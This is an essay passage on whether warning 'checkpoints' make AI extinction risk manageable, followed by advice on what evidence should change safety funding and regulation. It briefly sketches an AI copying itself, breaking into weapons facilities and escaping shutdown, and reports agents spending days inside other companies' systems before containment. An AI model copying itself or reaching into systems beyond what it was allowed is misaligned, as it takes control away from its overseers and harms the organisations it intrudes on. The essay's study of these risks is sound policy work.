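Some researchers think people can safely wait because a catastrophe would come only after many obvious warning signs, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call checkpoints in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations before a superintelligent AI could do without people, and give it control of weapons before it could kill large numbers of them directly. They argue that robotics advances much more slowly than software, so each step would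 give people time to notice and stop. They conclude that extinction by AI shouldn't be a global priority, although they support some research on it, especially if it also helps with present problems.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after, and they put little trust in the later ones. A system better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons facilities, and copy itself to other computers before anyone shut it down. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising. But developers would have to recognise that they were about to build one, and competitors would all have to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

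Swoboda and colleagues' case against the later checkpoints depends partly on defining a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, which makes it unsurprising that it gets past human defences. Intelligence alone doesn't produce copper or repair a power station, and Richards and colleagues are right that physical dependence would slow a machine down. But the checkpoints they describe are mostly on the path to extinction. People could permanently lose control of AI systems while still running the mines and power stations those systems needed, just as a dictator depends on farmers who can't remove him.

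The objection about recognition has become stronger since both papers appeared. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. In July 2026 OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing and contained them, but only after they had spent days in other companies' systems. By 2023 Schmidt had begun to warn of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

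A checkpoint is useful only if someone is watching it, has the authority to act, and can act before the system completes the remaining steps. A conditional commitment has nearly the same requirements. Anyone who wants to rely on automated chip factories as a warning sign should therefore say who will measure the automation, what level will count, and what a government will do at that level, rather than counting on people to improvise well.

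### What should change an investment at review

Before each review, a funder or regulator should write down which observations would change its decision. Otherwise it can easily explain away any evidence against its current view, whether that evidence is an alarming result or a year without one.

Suppose a funder puts the chance that a danger is real at 5%. She thinks this year's tests have a 60% chance of showing a certain behaviour if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing the behaviour would triple the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, raising her probability to about 14%. Not seeing it would halve the odds, lowering her probability to about 2.6%. If she would revise her estimate only when the behaviour appears, she isn't using the tests as evidence.

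With the invented costs from the start of the section, the reporting rule was worth adopting at a probability of at least 1%, the halt that regulators could lift early at 6%, and the year-long halt at 20%. The reporting rule is therefore worth adopting whatever the test shows, and the year-long halt isn't worth adopting either way. Only the decision about the halt that regulators could lift early depends on the result, so the test is most useful to people considering it.

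Several things should raise an investment:

- Behaviour known only from tests appears in a real system.
- The expected arrival moves closer than the lead time of the safety work.
- A pilot shows that a measure works, or that it costs less than people thought.
- A company withdraws a commitment that others were relying on, or stops giving outsiders access.

Others should lower it, or move the money elsewhere:

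- More capable systems repeatedly fail to show the predicted behaviour in tests they can't recognise as tests.
- Researchers find that a necessary step can't happen, as physicists did with the fear of igniting the air.
- The measure doesn't work. The danger may be as large as before, but this is no longer the way to reduce it.
- Someone else has started to pay for the same work.
- People relax a restriction in stages, as biologists did after Asilomar, and no harm follows.

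News coverage belongs on neither list unless it reports new facts, and a year without an accident is weak evidence if few systems could have caused one. The size of the change should also fit the measure. A funder can double a research grant on modest evidence and halve it again the next year. But a laboratory that loses its staff when funding falls can't rehire them in a month, so steady funding has value in itself.

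Restrictions need to expire on a set date unless legislators renew them, so that someone has to justify them again with current evidence. Monitoring should usually continue after a restriction ends, because it would show whether the restriction ended too soon. A yearly review of both is often enough, provided that a serious incident prompts an earlier one. A regulator who had reviewed the evidence on AI agents in June 2026 would have needed to review it again in August.
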